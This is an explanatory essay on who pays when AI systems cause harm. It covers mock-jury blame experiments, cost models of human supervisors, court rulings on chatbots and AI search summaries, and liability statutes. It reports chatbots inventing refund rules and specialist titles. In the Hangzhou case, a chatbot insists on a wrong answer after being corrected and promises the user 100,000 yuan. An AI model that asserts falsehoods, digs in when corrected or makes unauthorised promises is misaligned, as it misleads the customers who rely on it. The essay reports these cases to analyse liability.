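- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice and shares them online. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
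- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan, adds a weekly fast that a friend recommended, and ends up in hospital.

The researchers wrote the kidnapping and diet stories so that the company had not contributed to the harm.

Participants first learned a simplified legal test. An action counted as fault if it was careless, the harm was foreseeable, and the harm would probably not have happened without it. In phase 1, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. In phase 2, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three. In phase 3, they learned the legal rules that set how much each party pays based on its fault, then divided the fault once more while an on-screen calculator showed the amounts.

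Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The AI received some fault in 97 of the 389 usable judgements. The share was nearly 40% for the novel and the deleted data, but only 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. One participant put the AI's fault at 65% for deleting the data and did not blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Participants who saw more human-like qualities in everyday AI systems were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI.

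Nguyen and colleagues measured blame leakage in two ways. The absolute measure assumes that the company should take over all of the AI's fault, as an employer takes over an employee's, and counts any shortfall as leakage. The proportional measure assumes only that the remaining parties' shares should grow in proportion until they total 100%. American courts usually reallocate fault this way when one wrongdoer is bankrupt or immune. Leakage is then any shortfall from the company's enlarged share.

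Three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked novel identically in phase 1, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. The company should end up with 40 + 15 = 55% on the absolute measure and 40/85, or about 47%, on the proportional measure. In phase 2 the three participants' answers differed. The last column shows what the company would owe if it paid only for its own share.

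| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 points | None | $55,000 |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | None | $47,000 |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points | $30,000 |

Participant C assigned the company less fault than before, although the only new information was that software cannot be at fault. The participant also raised the victim's share of the fault from 10% to 25%.

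Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). The extra fault went only to the victim in 23 of the 71, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of the 95 judgements (27%) that remained after excluding two that had given the AI all the fault. Across all 389 judgements, including those that never blamed the AI, the rates were about 18% and 7%.

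The 27% probably understates how often a company benefits. For the participant who gave the AI 65% and the company nothing, the company's proportional share is still zero after scaling up, so the company cannot fall short of it even if the victim and the user take over the entire 65%. The 73% is probably too high, because it counts participant B, who may simply have made the numbers add up.

The experiment also had no version in which a company employee did what the AI did. The law would normally add the employee's fault to the company's without asking the jury to allocate it. When jurors had to allocate the AI's fault themselves, most of those who blamed it did not assign all of that fault to the company. On that comparison, a company that replaces an employee with software may owe less for the same mistake, which would be negative excess blame.

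Learning the financial consequences of their answers did little to change the jurors' judgements. Some participants in phase 3 learned rules under which a small change in percentages has a large effect, such as a rule that bars a victim with half the fault from recovering anything. The researchers expected them to adjust their answers to help the victim, but only 10 of 258 judgements crossed the relevant threshold, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant who crossed it raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the user's share as well, and justified this by assuming a promise that the story did not mention.

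Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for firms and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Under this rule, the victim in participant C's case could collect $75,000 from the company instead of $30,000, but would not recover the $15,000 lost by taking on more of the fault.

The stories were a paragraph long, no lawyers argued, and participants did not deliberate with other jurors. All the participants had a university degree. The leakage figures come from 97 judgements by 74 people. Participants could see their earlier answers, which probably discouraged large changes. A real jury that discussed the case might notice that the company was being treated too leniently, or one persuasive juror might convince the others to blame the victim.

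### Doctors who disagree with the software

Radiologists face a different problem, because the software may be right when they are wrong. In a mock-jury experiment about a missed brain bleed, 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist when an AI had caught the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), jurors are less likely to fault a radiologist who agreed with the AI, especially if the jurors know the AI's error rate.

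AJMC reports a later experiment with 282 adults, published in *Nature Health*. In its scenario, a patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The hospital gives a drug that worsens the bleeding, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, already knowing the AI's finding. In the other, the radiologist reads it first without the AI and again with it, and wrongly reports no bleeding both times.

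After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two readings. The latter proportion is close to that found when the radiologist used no AI, so the extra reading removed roughly all the liability that the AI's correct warning had added.

The second reading did not help this patient, but jurors could reasonably take it as a sign of care. In practice it might help other patients, since a doctor who forms an opinion before seeing the machine's is less likely to copy it. A hospital that adopted double readings to protect its doctors could end up safer too, though this would take more of their time. The experiment did not cover cases in which the AI also misses the problem, so nobody knows whether reading twice would protect the doctor then.

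### What a person beside the machine is worth to the firm

All these experiments fixed the harm in advance, so the person working with the machine prevented none of it. Participants in the driving and bail studies still assigned the machine less of the blame. A firm can therefore reduce its share of the blame by adding a person, whether or not that person improves safety.

The worked example shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose the firm's $2,000 supervisor takes a share of the blame in line with the scores in the experiments, instead of half.

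| Arrangement at *m* = 1.44 | Share of the penalty left with the firm | Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | – | – | 1.20% | $52,000 |
| Machine alone | 100% | $12,000 | 0.83% | $54,000 |
| With a monitor, as in Awad and Levine | 79% | $10,650 | 0.94% | $53,290 |
| With a handoff, as in Avery | 15% | $4,700 | 2.13% | $41,410 |

The 79% is the ratio of the machine's blame score with a human monitor to its score without one (59.5 to 75.6). A monitor who takes only a fifth of the blame saves the firm barely enough to cover the monitor's salary, and the firm still keeps its staff. In the last row the firm automates, cuts its safety spending by more than half and has nearly twice as many accidents as its staff would have. That row is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because blame scores are not shares of a damages award and Avery's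 15 comes from a question that made people choose between the driver and the company.

If the taxi company employed the supervisor, vicarious liability would cancel the saving in court, and having a supervisor could even increase what the company owes. A pedestrian hit by an unsupervised taxi may have to prove a defect or a careless decision at headquarters, but has a simpler claim if a supervisor was looking at the wrong screen.

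The company was a developer in both studies, having designed the car in Awad and Levine's crashes and created the AI in Avery's. If a taxi company buys its driving software and employs its own supervisors, jurors who shift blame from the software to a supervisor also shift costs from the developer to the taxi company. The developer would gain from a rule requiring constant human supervision, and the taxi company would pay for it in both wages and damages.

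A good expert witness might undo some of this protection. Avery repeated the bail experiment with 80 people and told half of them about research showing that handoffs set up the person taking over to fail. The average answer in that group was 49.4, almost an even split of blame between the judge and the AI, against 38.3 in the other group. The difference is only just statistically significant, and participants heard no reply from the other side. Answers also varied more among those who had read about the research, and Avery suggests that some of them may have blamed the judge more after learning how badly people handle handoffs.

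## Court rulings against firms that deployed AI

Researchers could show people the same harm with and without a machine in the experiments, but a real court sees only one version. Since 2024, courts in at least four countries have ruled on automated systems that dealt with the public without an employee in between, mostly in cases about false statements by chatbots and AI search summaries.

| Court | Defendant | Defendant's role | Subject of the dispute | Result |
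|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia | Air Canada | Deployer | Refund rules | Firm had to pay |
| Higher Regional Court of Hamm | Aesthetify, a beauty clinic | Deployer | Doctors' qualifications | Order against the firm |
| Munich regional court | Google | Both | Scam allegations against a publisher | Order against the firm |
| Hamburg regional court | Operator of the chatbot Grok | Both | An association's funding | Firm liable |
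| Berlin regional court | A search engine operator | Both | Trademarks and unfair competition | Claims rejected |
| Hangzhou Internet Court | A chatbot provider | Apparently both | Facts about a university campus | Claim dismissed |
| Georgia state court | OpenAI | Both | An invented accusation of embezzlement | Judgment for the firm |

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so it may have been the developer too.

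### The airline's refund advice

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to its answer, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by filling in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The answer linked to another page of the site with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip.

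Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the refund within a week. The airline refused. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat in February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" and noted the problem so the airline could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result.

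Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, that would also free the airline from responsibility for its employees' statements. Rivers took this argument to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot just part of the website, and the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

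Rivers then found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, although there was no evidence about how it had built or tested the chatbot. The airline's best argument was that the correct policy was one click away, but Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or check one against the other. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so that defence failed. With better preparation, it might have done better on both points.

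Rivers set the damages at $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and fees. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the airline owed $812.02 in Canadian dollars. Rivers made two $10 addition errors, which left the award $20 lower than the ruling's own figures support.

### The clinic's invented specialists

The clearest case of a firm that only deployed its system comes from Germany. The managing directors of Aesthetify, a beauty clinic business, are doctors known on television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025 its website chatbot confirmed to a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then offered to book an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it gave the doctors specialist titles that do not exist. Neither doctor has completed any specialist training of this kind.

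Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, demanded that the clinic pay €260 in costs and promise not to repeat the claims, with a penalty if it did. The clinic admitted the error, switched the chatbot off and had it changed. The changes added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that blocked the word in answers. But the clinic refused to sign the promise or pay, so the association sued.

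The clinic argued that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own web pages, which contained no false claims about the two men. It said the software worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so its answers did not result from any human decision, and nobody could tell whether the question, the data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. It also argued that it could not have foreseen the answers, and that customers know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles.

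On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of the clinic's arguments. It treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own commercial conduct, because the clinic had put the system into operation and could control it. The court took the clinic's quick repair of the chatbot as proof of that control. The judges relied on a 2021 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had attributed contracts assembled by software to the firm operating it. They held the clinic responsible even though the chatbot's reasoning was opaque, and also made it answer for its contractor.

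The judges added that the clinic should have foreseen the problem anyway, because people considering a cosmetic procedure want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the clinic advertised the specialist titles of its other doctors. The court did not decide whether a firm is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

The judges disagreed with the last defence's view of customers. They reasoned that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's because they think machines make fewer mistakes, and that the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. They cited no evidence for this claim about the public.

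The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and to pay the €260 plus interest. Each breach of the order to stop could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The court awarded no damages, since the association had lost nothing. The defendant was the two doctors' company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as responsible. The doctors would face detention only if the company broke the order. The court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

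### Google's scam warnings

Google shows AI Overviews, short answers written by its AI, above its search results. In January 2026, searches for a German publishing house and the word for "scam" brought up overviews that began with "Yes". They linked the publisher to fraud and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. One advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about other companies, did not mention the publisher.

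The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to the address they had used and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the first complaint, a similar overview was still appearing. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Its overviews later changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

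On 28 May 2026 a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making eight kinds of statement about the publisher, with the same maximum fine as in Hamm (LG München I, 2026). Under German law, a search engine that only links to other people's pages is an indirect participant in any harm those pages cause, and usually has to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation. A firm that makes a statement itself is directly liable and can be ordered to stop, whether or not it was careless. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording, structure and advice, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and only Google controlled the AI and its algorithms.

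Google relied on earlier rulings that protect search engines because nobody could use the internet without them. The judges answered that people can find what they need from the links alone, so the overview is useful but not necessary. Google could also check an overview against its source pages, whereas it cannot verify every page it links to.

The court also argued that responsibility should fall on the firm that ran the machine, because if Google were not liable, the publisher might have had nobody to sue. The websites behind the overview had never made the false claims.

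Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared an overview to a newspaper headline that readers can understand without turning the page. German publishers are liable for such headlines even if the article inside corrects them. The judges added that an overview would not be much use if everyone had to check it. The Hamm court's reasoning about the chatbot was similar. Both firms wanted customers to use the machine for convenience without relying on its accuracy.

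The German ruling against Google is an interim order and awarded no damages. Tech Times reported on 12 June 2026 that Google would appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*).

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this view. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle on competition grounds, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's false statement. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident database, identifies the chatbot as Grok on X, which wrongly claimed that a German association received government money.

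Vetrugno's list leaves out a ruling that went the other way. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin regional court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought users understand such summaries as condensed versions of other people's websites, and that the search operator only supplies the technical framework. The Munich case involved a different kind of claim, so the rulings do not strictly conflict. But the courts disagreed about how an ordinary user understands an AI summary, and the Munich court's whole argument depends on that.

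### Claims that failed elsewhere

The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a Chinese student's claim for compensation from a chatbot's provider, according to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*. The chatbot had given the student wrong information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, it insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. The promise did not bind the firm, because an AI is not a legal person. The court also treated the chatbot as a service, for which the provider is liable only if it was at fault. It found no fault, because the provider had warned users about the chatbot's limits and had taken measures against invented answers, and the student had shown no actual harm.

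In an American case, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary wrongly included an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, Mark Walters. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, because Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and quickly realised that the accusation was false. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss.

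Neither case is much help to a firm whose chatbot serves its own customers. The Chinese chatbot was a general-purpose service describing another organization's campus, while Air Canada's answered questions about the airline's own refunds. A customer has far more reason to rely on an airline's chatbot about the airline's own rules, and DLA Piper had found no American decision on a chatbot of that kind by June 2026. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, also knew of no reported South African ruling by October.

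### The same mistake by an employee

None of these courts asked whether the firm would have paid less if an employee had made the same mistake, and the legal tests did not require them to. For most of the claims, the firm would probably have owed the same.

Moffatt's case allows a rough comparison between human and machine errors. On the day of the booking, Moffatt also spoke by telephone to an Air Canada representative, who quoted a fare of about $380 each way. If the representative had given the wrong advice about refunds, the airline would have been responsible and Moffatt would have lost the same amount. The damages depended on the ticket prices, not on who gave the advice, so the accident model's multiplier for machine failures, *m*, was 1 for the damages.

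Misrepresentation law leaves little room for any other result, because it compensates a measurable loss that a judge who dislikes chatbots cannot adjust. The judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiments were harsher on the driverless taxi when they had to divide fault by percentage or set damages for pain, neither of which can be calculated. Contract claims work in much the same way. A court asks what the firm appeared to agree to, then awards what the customer would have had if the firm had kept its word.

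The German orders fit the same pattern. A firm whose copywriter invented a medical title would also face an order to stop, even without proof of carelessness. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, explains that once a court treats an AI's output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text itself. Google's AI summaries had less protection than its list of links, but no less than summaries written by its own staff would have had.

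Courts have so far been more willing to attribute a machine's statements to a firm than to attribute its promises. In British Columbia, a chatbot's words were treated as the airline's because the chatbot was not a separate legal entity, whereas in Hangzhou a chatbot's promise was not attributed to anyone because the chatbot was not a legal person. A court that applied the Hangzhou reasoning to an ordinary promise, such as a discount, would release a firm from a commitment that an employee could have made on its behalf. The 100,000 yuan offer was absurd, however, and a company could probably have escaped it even if a junior employee had made it, by showing that the employee lacked the authority.

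Lawyers in South Africa were still explaining the Air Canada case to clients more than two years after the ruling. A telephone agent's $650.88 error would hardly have been news in Vancouver. Whether the publicity drove away any passengers is unknown, but a mistake can become much better known if a machine made it, even when the damages are the same.

### How a machine can raise or lower what a firm owes

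The law stops treating harm caused by an employee and harm caused by a machine alike when a claim depends on carelessness, defects or punishment. The table compares the two situations.

| Type of claim | Employee | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Firm pays the customer's loss | Usually the same |
| Careless injury | Firm pays if the employee was careless | Claimant must find carelessness by the firm or its suppliers |
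| Defective product | Not available | Manufacturer pays without proof of carelessness |
| Punitive damages in the United States | Often only if managers were involved | Managers chose the machine, so involvement is easier to show |

Using a machine instead of an employee adds liability most obviously through product claims, because an employee is not a product. These claims usually fall on the developer or seller, and on the deployer only if it also made the product or counts as its maker.

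In California and many other states, an employer owes punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if someone in management authorised it, approved it afterwards, or knowingly kept a dangerous employee on. A taxi driver's recklessness will usually not meet that test. But managers decide how to test a driverless taxi and when to put it on the road, so a claimant only needs to show that they knew of a serious danger and ignored it. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, although that car had a driver, whom the jury found mostly at fault.

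A firm can also hardly claim that it could not foresee a chatbot's errors when the industry knows that chatbots invent answers. The Hamm judges thought it should have been obvious to the clinic and its contractor that the chatbot might do this when asked a predictable question. Scale adds to a firm's legal exposure as well, because a chatbot that misunderstands the refund policy can mislead everyone who asks about it until somebody notices, while a telephone agent with the same misunderstanding misleads only the callers who reach that agent.

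A firm can avoid liability for a machine's error by proving that it took care, whereas vicarious liability makes it responsible for a careless employee even if the firm itself took care. The Chinese provider escaped liability because its warnings and safeguards were good enough, even though its AI gave a wrong answer. Air Canada's case also formally rested on carelessness, so the airline could have used the same defence. DLA Piper suggests that courts are in effect holding firms strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, but Air Canada lost partly because it brought no evidence that it had taken care.

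Warnings protect some firms more than others. They helped OpenAI and the Chinese provider, whose users knew they were talking to a general-purpose AI. The Munich judges noted that Google's overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable, which suggests that a prominent warning might have helped the company. But they also held that readers' ability to check a statement does not normally free its author from liability. A warning could help a deployer least when its customers depend heavily on the chatbot, since somebody booking a flight can't rely on a refund policy that is only possibly true.

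Difficulty proving the cause of an error can also protect a firm. The clinic's argument that nobody could trace the cause of the error failed because only the statement mattered under German unfair competition law. In a claim for a defective product or an injury caused by carelessness, the same uncertainty could defeat the victim. The pedestrian hit by the driverless taxi, for example, might need engineers to explain why the software did not brake.

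### Laws that decide who pays

Lawmakers have started to settle some of these questions by statute. California bars both developers and deployers from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, so the clinic could not have used that defence there. But it could still have argued that the invented titles were unforeseeable, or that a patient who ignored the doctors' profiles was partly to blame.

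Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, that divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. The law gives a deployer a reason to keep records of what the developer promised and what the deployer itself tested, because both affect how much of the fault each firm bears.

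Suppose a loan officer at a Colorado bank rejects an applicant because of race, causing a $100,000 loss. The bank is liable for the full amount because it employs the officer. Suppose instead that the bank relied on a scoring system it had bought, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the bank. If each pays only for its own share, the bank owes $40,000. The statute has then created negative excess blame, because the bank owes less for the same discrimination when it uses the system. The victim is no worse off as long as the developer can pay. The bank could lose this advantage by agreeing in its contract to cover the developer's liability, which a large developer may insist on.

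The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under rules dating from 1985, so a driverless taxi sold in November 2026 could fall under different rules from one sold in January 2027, even if they had identical crashes.

The directive's strict liability falls mainly on manufacturers. A deployer that merely uses somebody else's system is not one, and claims against it still depend on national law. It becomes a manufacturer under the directive in several situations:

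- It developed the product for its own use.
- It had the product designed or made for it, or put its own name on the product and so presented itself as the manufacturer.
- It substantially modified a product that was already on the market, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplied it or put it into service.

Under the first of these, a taxi company that wrote its own driving software and never sold it would count as the manufacturer, although it might escape strict product liability in the United States. A firm that retrains a bought model on its own data might fall under the third, though courts will have to decide how much retraining counts as substantial.

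The directive also makes it easier for a victim to prove a case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume it unless the firm disproves it. A firm that refuses to disclose relevant evidence faces a similar presumption. Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so if a developer is insolvent, the victim can recover the full amount from the other firm. Colorado's bank would be worse off under that rule.

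The directive would not have changed the rulings on false statements, because it compensates people for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss such as an expensive plane ticket or a damaged business reputation. Its preamble also excludes information itself from the definition of a product. If a chatbot gave somebody dangerous medical advice, the firm would probably argue that the harm came from information, and the victim would argue that it came from defective software. The directive does not clearly settle that dispute.

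### Disputes that never produce a ruling

Seven rulings are too few to measure excess blame, and they are not a random sample of complaints about machines. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers (2009) found that about two thirds of civil cases in two American federal districts settled. Many more complaints never become lawsuits, because the customer gives up or the firm pays at once.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein (1984) explained why court judgments can be a misleading sample of disputes. Firms settle the claims they expect to lose and claimants drop the hopeless ones, so the cases that go to judgment tend to be the doubtful ones, plus a few in which one side badly misjudged its chances. If juries were harsher on machines, firms would soon learn to expect it and would pay more to settle. The excess blame would then raise confidential settlements and insurance premiums, while the rate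 at which firms won in court might hardly change.

The two rulings against deployers also depended on unusually stubborn defendants. Air Canada fought over a few hundred dollars after one of its own representatives had admitted the chatbot's error. Aesthetify, a clinic, had already fixed its chatbot but refused to pay €260. A company that cared more about its reputation, or had better legal advice, would have paid and avoided a ruling. Aesthetify also faced a claimant that could sue without having lost anything, and most countries restrict which organisations can do that.

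As DLA Piper points out, neither case involved a major incident. Jurors have the most freedom to punish a firm for using a machine in serious injury claims, but these are also the claims a firm has the strongest reason to settle for a large sum before a verdict. The published rulings therefore mainly cover small mistakes where a customer saved a screenshot and the harm was easy to price. Claims against firms that concealed their automation are probably missing too, since a customer who thinks a person made the mistake has no reason to mention a machine.

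## Evidence on safety spending and on the decision to automate

After one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, Uber settled with her relatives within two weeks on undisclosed terms. It also stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh, it put two employees in each car instead of one and left on the car's factory emergency braking, which it had disabled before the crash. Marchant and Bazzi note that the car's lidar reportedly detected Herzberg six seconds before the impact, early enough to stop.

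The braking probably made each mile safer, while the pause prevented crashes only by keeping the cars off the road. The settlement kept the case away from a jury but did not improve safety. In the accident model, a bigger penalty raises safety spending until the firm gives up the machine. Legal protection reduces the penalty and so weakens both effects. We can't tell from Uber's case how much public blame mattered, because Arizona's governor had also suspended the company's permission to test there.

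### Manufacturers' research spending

Most of the statistical evidence concerns firms that make products, not firms that buy them. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers' liability costs in the early 1980s with their research intensity, meaning research spending relative to firm size. Liability costs raised research intensity by 15% at the average firm but lowered it where those costs were very high. The link was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

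The accident model predicts this pattern, but the study compares firms in a single period, and firms with dangerous products may do more research for other reasons. Research budgets also cover much more than safety. The result applies poorly to a bank that buys a loan-scoring system and does no research. Such a bank would spend on safety by testing the system, monitoring it and paying more for a better one.

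The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have since produced most of the evidence in this area. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a small model to explain why liability can push either way. A firm has an old technology and decides how hard to work on a new one. Each technology earns a profit *b* and injures somebody with probability *r*, and an injury costs the firm *H*, which includes staff time and damage to its reputation. If research that succeeds with probability *x* costs *x*²/2, the firm's best choice is

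*x* = (*b*new − *b*old) + (*r*old − *r*new) × *H*

A higher penalty encourages firms to develop a new technology that is safer than the old one and discourages them from developing one that is riskier. If the new technology is far more profitable, the firm will develop it whatever the penalty, unless the technology is extremely dangerous.

Galasso and Luo use the same *H* for both technologies. If the old technology is staff and the new one a machine, excess blame multiplies only the machine's penalty, and the last term becomes (*r*old − *m* × *r*new) × *H*. Suppose the staff's injury risk is 0.3, the machine's is 0.2, and the machine adds 0.1 to profit. With no excess blame, doubling *H* from 0.5 to 1 raises *x* from 0.15 to 0.20. At *m* = 2, the same doubling cuts *x* from 0.05 to zero, although the machine's injury risk is a third lower. When *m* exceeds *r*old/*r*new, here 1.5, every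 increase in damages makes the firm less willing to switch to the safer option.

### When the user of the device pays

Doctors resemble deployers more than manufacturers do, because they use devices that somebody else built and patients sue them when treatment goes wrong. Several American states have capped the damages patients can win for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo's *Punishing Robots* summarises their earlier study of these caps between 1985 and 2005, which found that a cap reduced medical device patenting by 15% on average. The fall was largest in the medical fields where patients were most likely to sue, and the caps did not seem to affect the best or the worst patents.

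The researchers think doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits were less willing to buy equipment that reduced the risk, such as monitoring devices, so manufacturers invented less of it. If the same holds for driverless taxis, blaming a taxi company for its cars' crashes gives the company a reason to demand safer software and the developer a reason to write it. But the study used patents to measure invention, and did not measure whether patients came to more harm in states with caps.

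### A radiation scare

The best evidence on how deployers react to public alarm comes from hospitals. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical center disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT brain scans because it had set the scanners incorrectly. Newspapers and television covered the story heavily, and more cases came to light. The liability rules did not change, so Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used the scare to study the effect of fear alone.

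Among older Americans covered by Medicare, the number of high-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to X-rays, MRI and ultrasound, and had not recovered by 2017. Within a given site, the rate at which hospitals replaced or substantially upgraded CT scanners rose by about 25% relative to chest X-ray equipment. Both changes were larger in California and Alabama, where the hospitals under federal investigation were located.

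Manufacturers responded to the new demand. Patents for radiation safety features more than doubled relative to other patents for the same kinds of device. Some new features were simple, like alerts when a dose was too high. Another was an image reconstruction method that allowed much lower doses but that the industry had shelved for decades, partly because it was slow. An imaging center in Minnesota advertised the lower dose, and its head of radiology called it "a real selling point".

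So alarm made these deployers both more cautious about using the machine and more willing to pay for a safer one. Slower automation and safer automation can happen together, and a study that counted only scans or only new scanners would have missed one of these responses. It is harder to say whether patients gained overall, because some of the missing scans were probably unnecessary and some might have caught a tumour.

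The scare is weak evidence about excess blame. Nobody can do a CT scan by hand, so patients had no human version to compare it with, and news reports made clear that technicians had caused the overdoses. Galasso and Luo studied perceived risk, which can change differently from blame. In their model, fear increases innovation when products are far from the safest feasible design and can reduce it when they are already close. This matters for AI because chatbots that still invent refund policies have plenty of room for improvement.

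### Suppliers that refuse to sell

Liability can also stop a deployer from automating by making suppliers unwilling to sell it what it needs. Many lawsuits drove Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, into bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. DuPont won every case, but the cases took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. It had earned only a few thousand dollars in total revenue from these implants. Many suppliers decided that selling materials to any implant maker was not worth the risk.

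*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the center of the lawsuits, with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, so a general loss of faith in implants does not explain the drop. Research on polymers did not decline, even at DuPont. Congress exempted material suppliers from most liability for implants in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without counting any harm those devices might have done.

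An AI deployer resembles the implant makers, and the developer resembles DuPont. If juries shift blame towards developers, a developer might refuse to supply clinics, even those willing to accept liability for their chatbots. Galasso and Luo expect this where harms are hard to predict and the buyers are small firms that could go bankrupt, and they name AI as a natural case. The comparison is imperfect because implants earned DuPont almost nothing, while many AI developers depend on business customers. Rather than refuse supply, these developers are more likely to raise prices, forbid certain uses or ask customers for an indemnity, a promise to cover the developer's liability.

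Since 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have also offered to indemnify business customers against certain copyright claims over AI output. Those indemnities don't cover an airline whose chatbot misstates a refund rule. Shifting the cost of failures from one firm to another improves safety only if the firm that ends up paying can reduce them.

### What lawsuits do while they last

In later work, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a large group of product liability suits over one category of device, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new product in that category to the Food and Drug Administration. The suits lasted about seven years on average. Competitors also submitted fewer new products in the category, but the drop was smaller. Submissions recovered soon after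 the litigation ended, and firms' patenting never slowed.

The devices that firms introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones, according to reports of deaths and injuries. Firms also filed more safety patents. Blame seems to have made the products safer but also delayed them.

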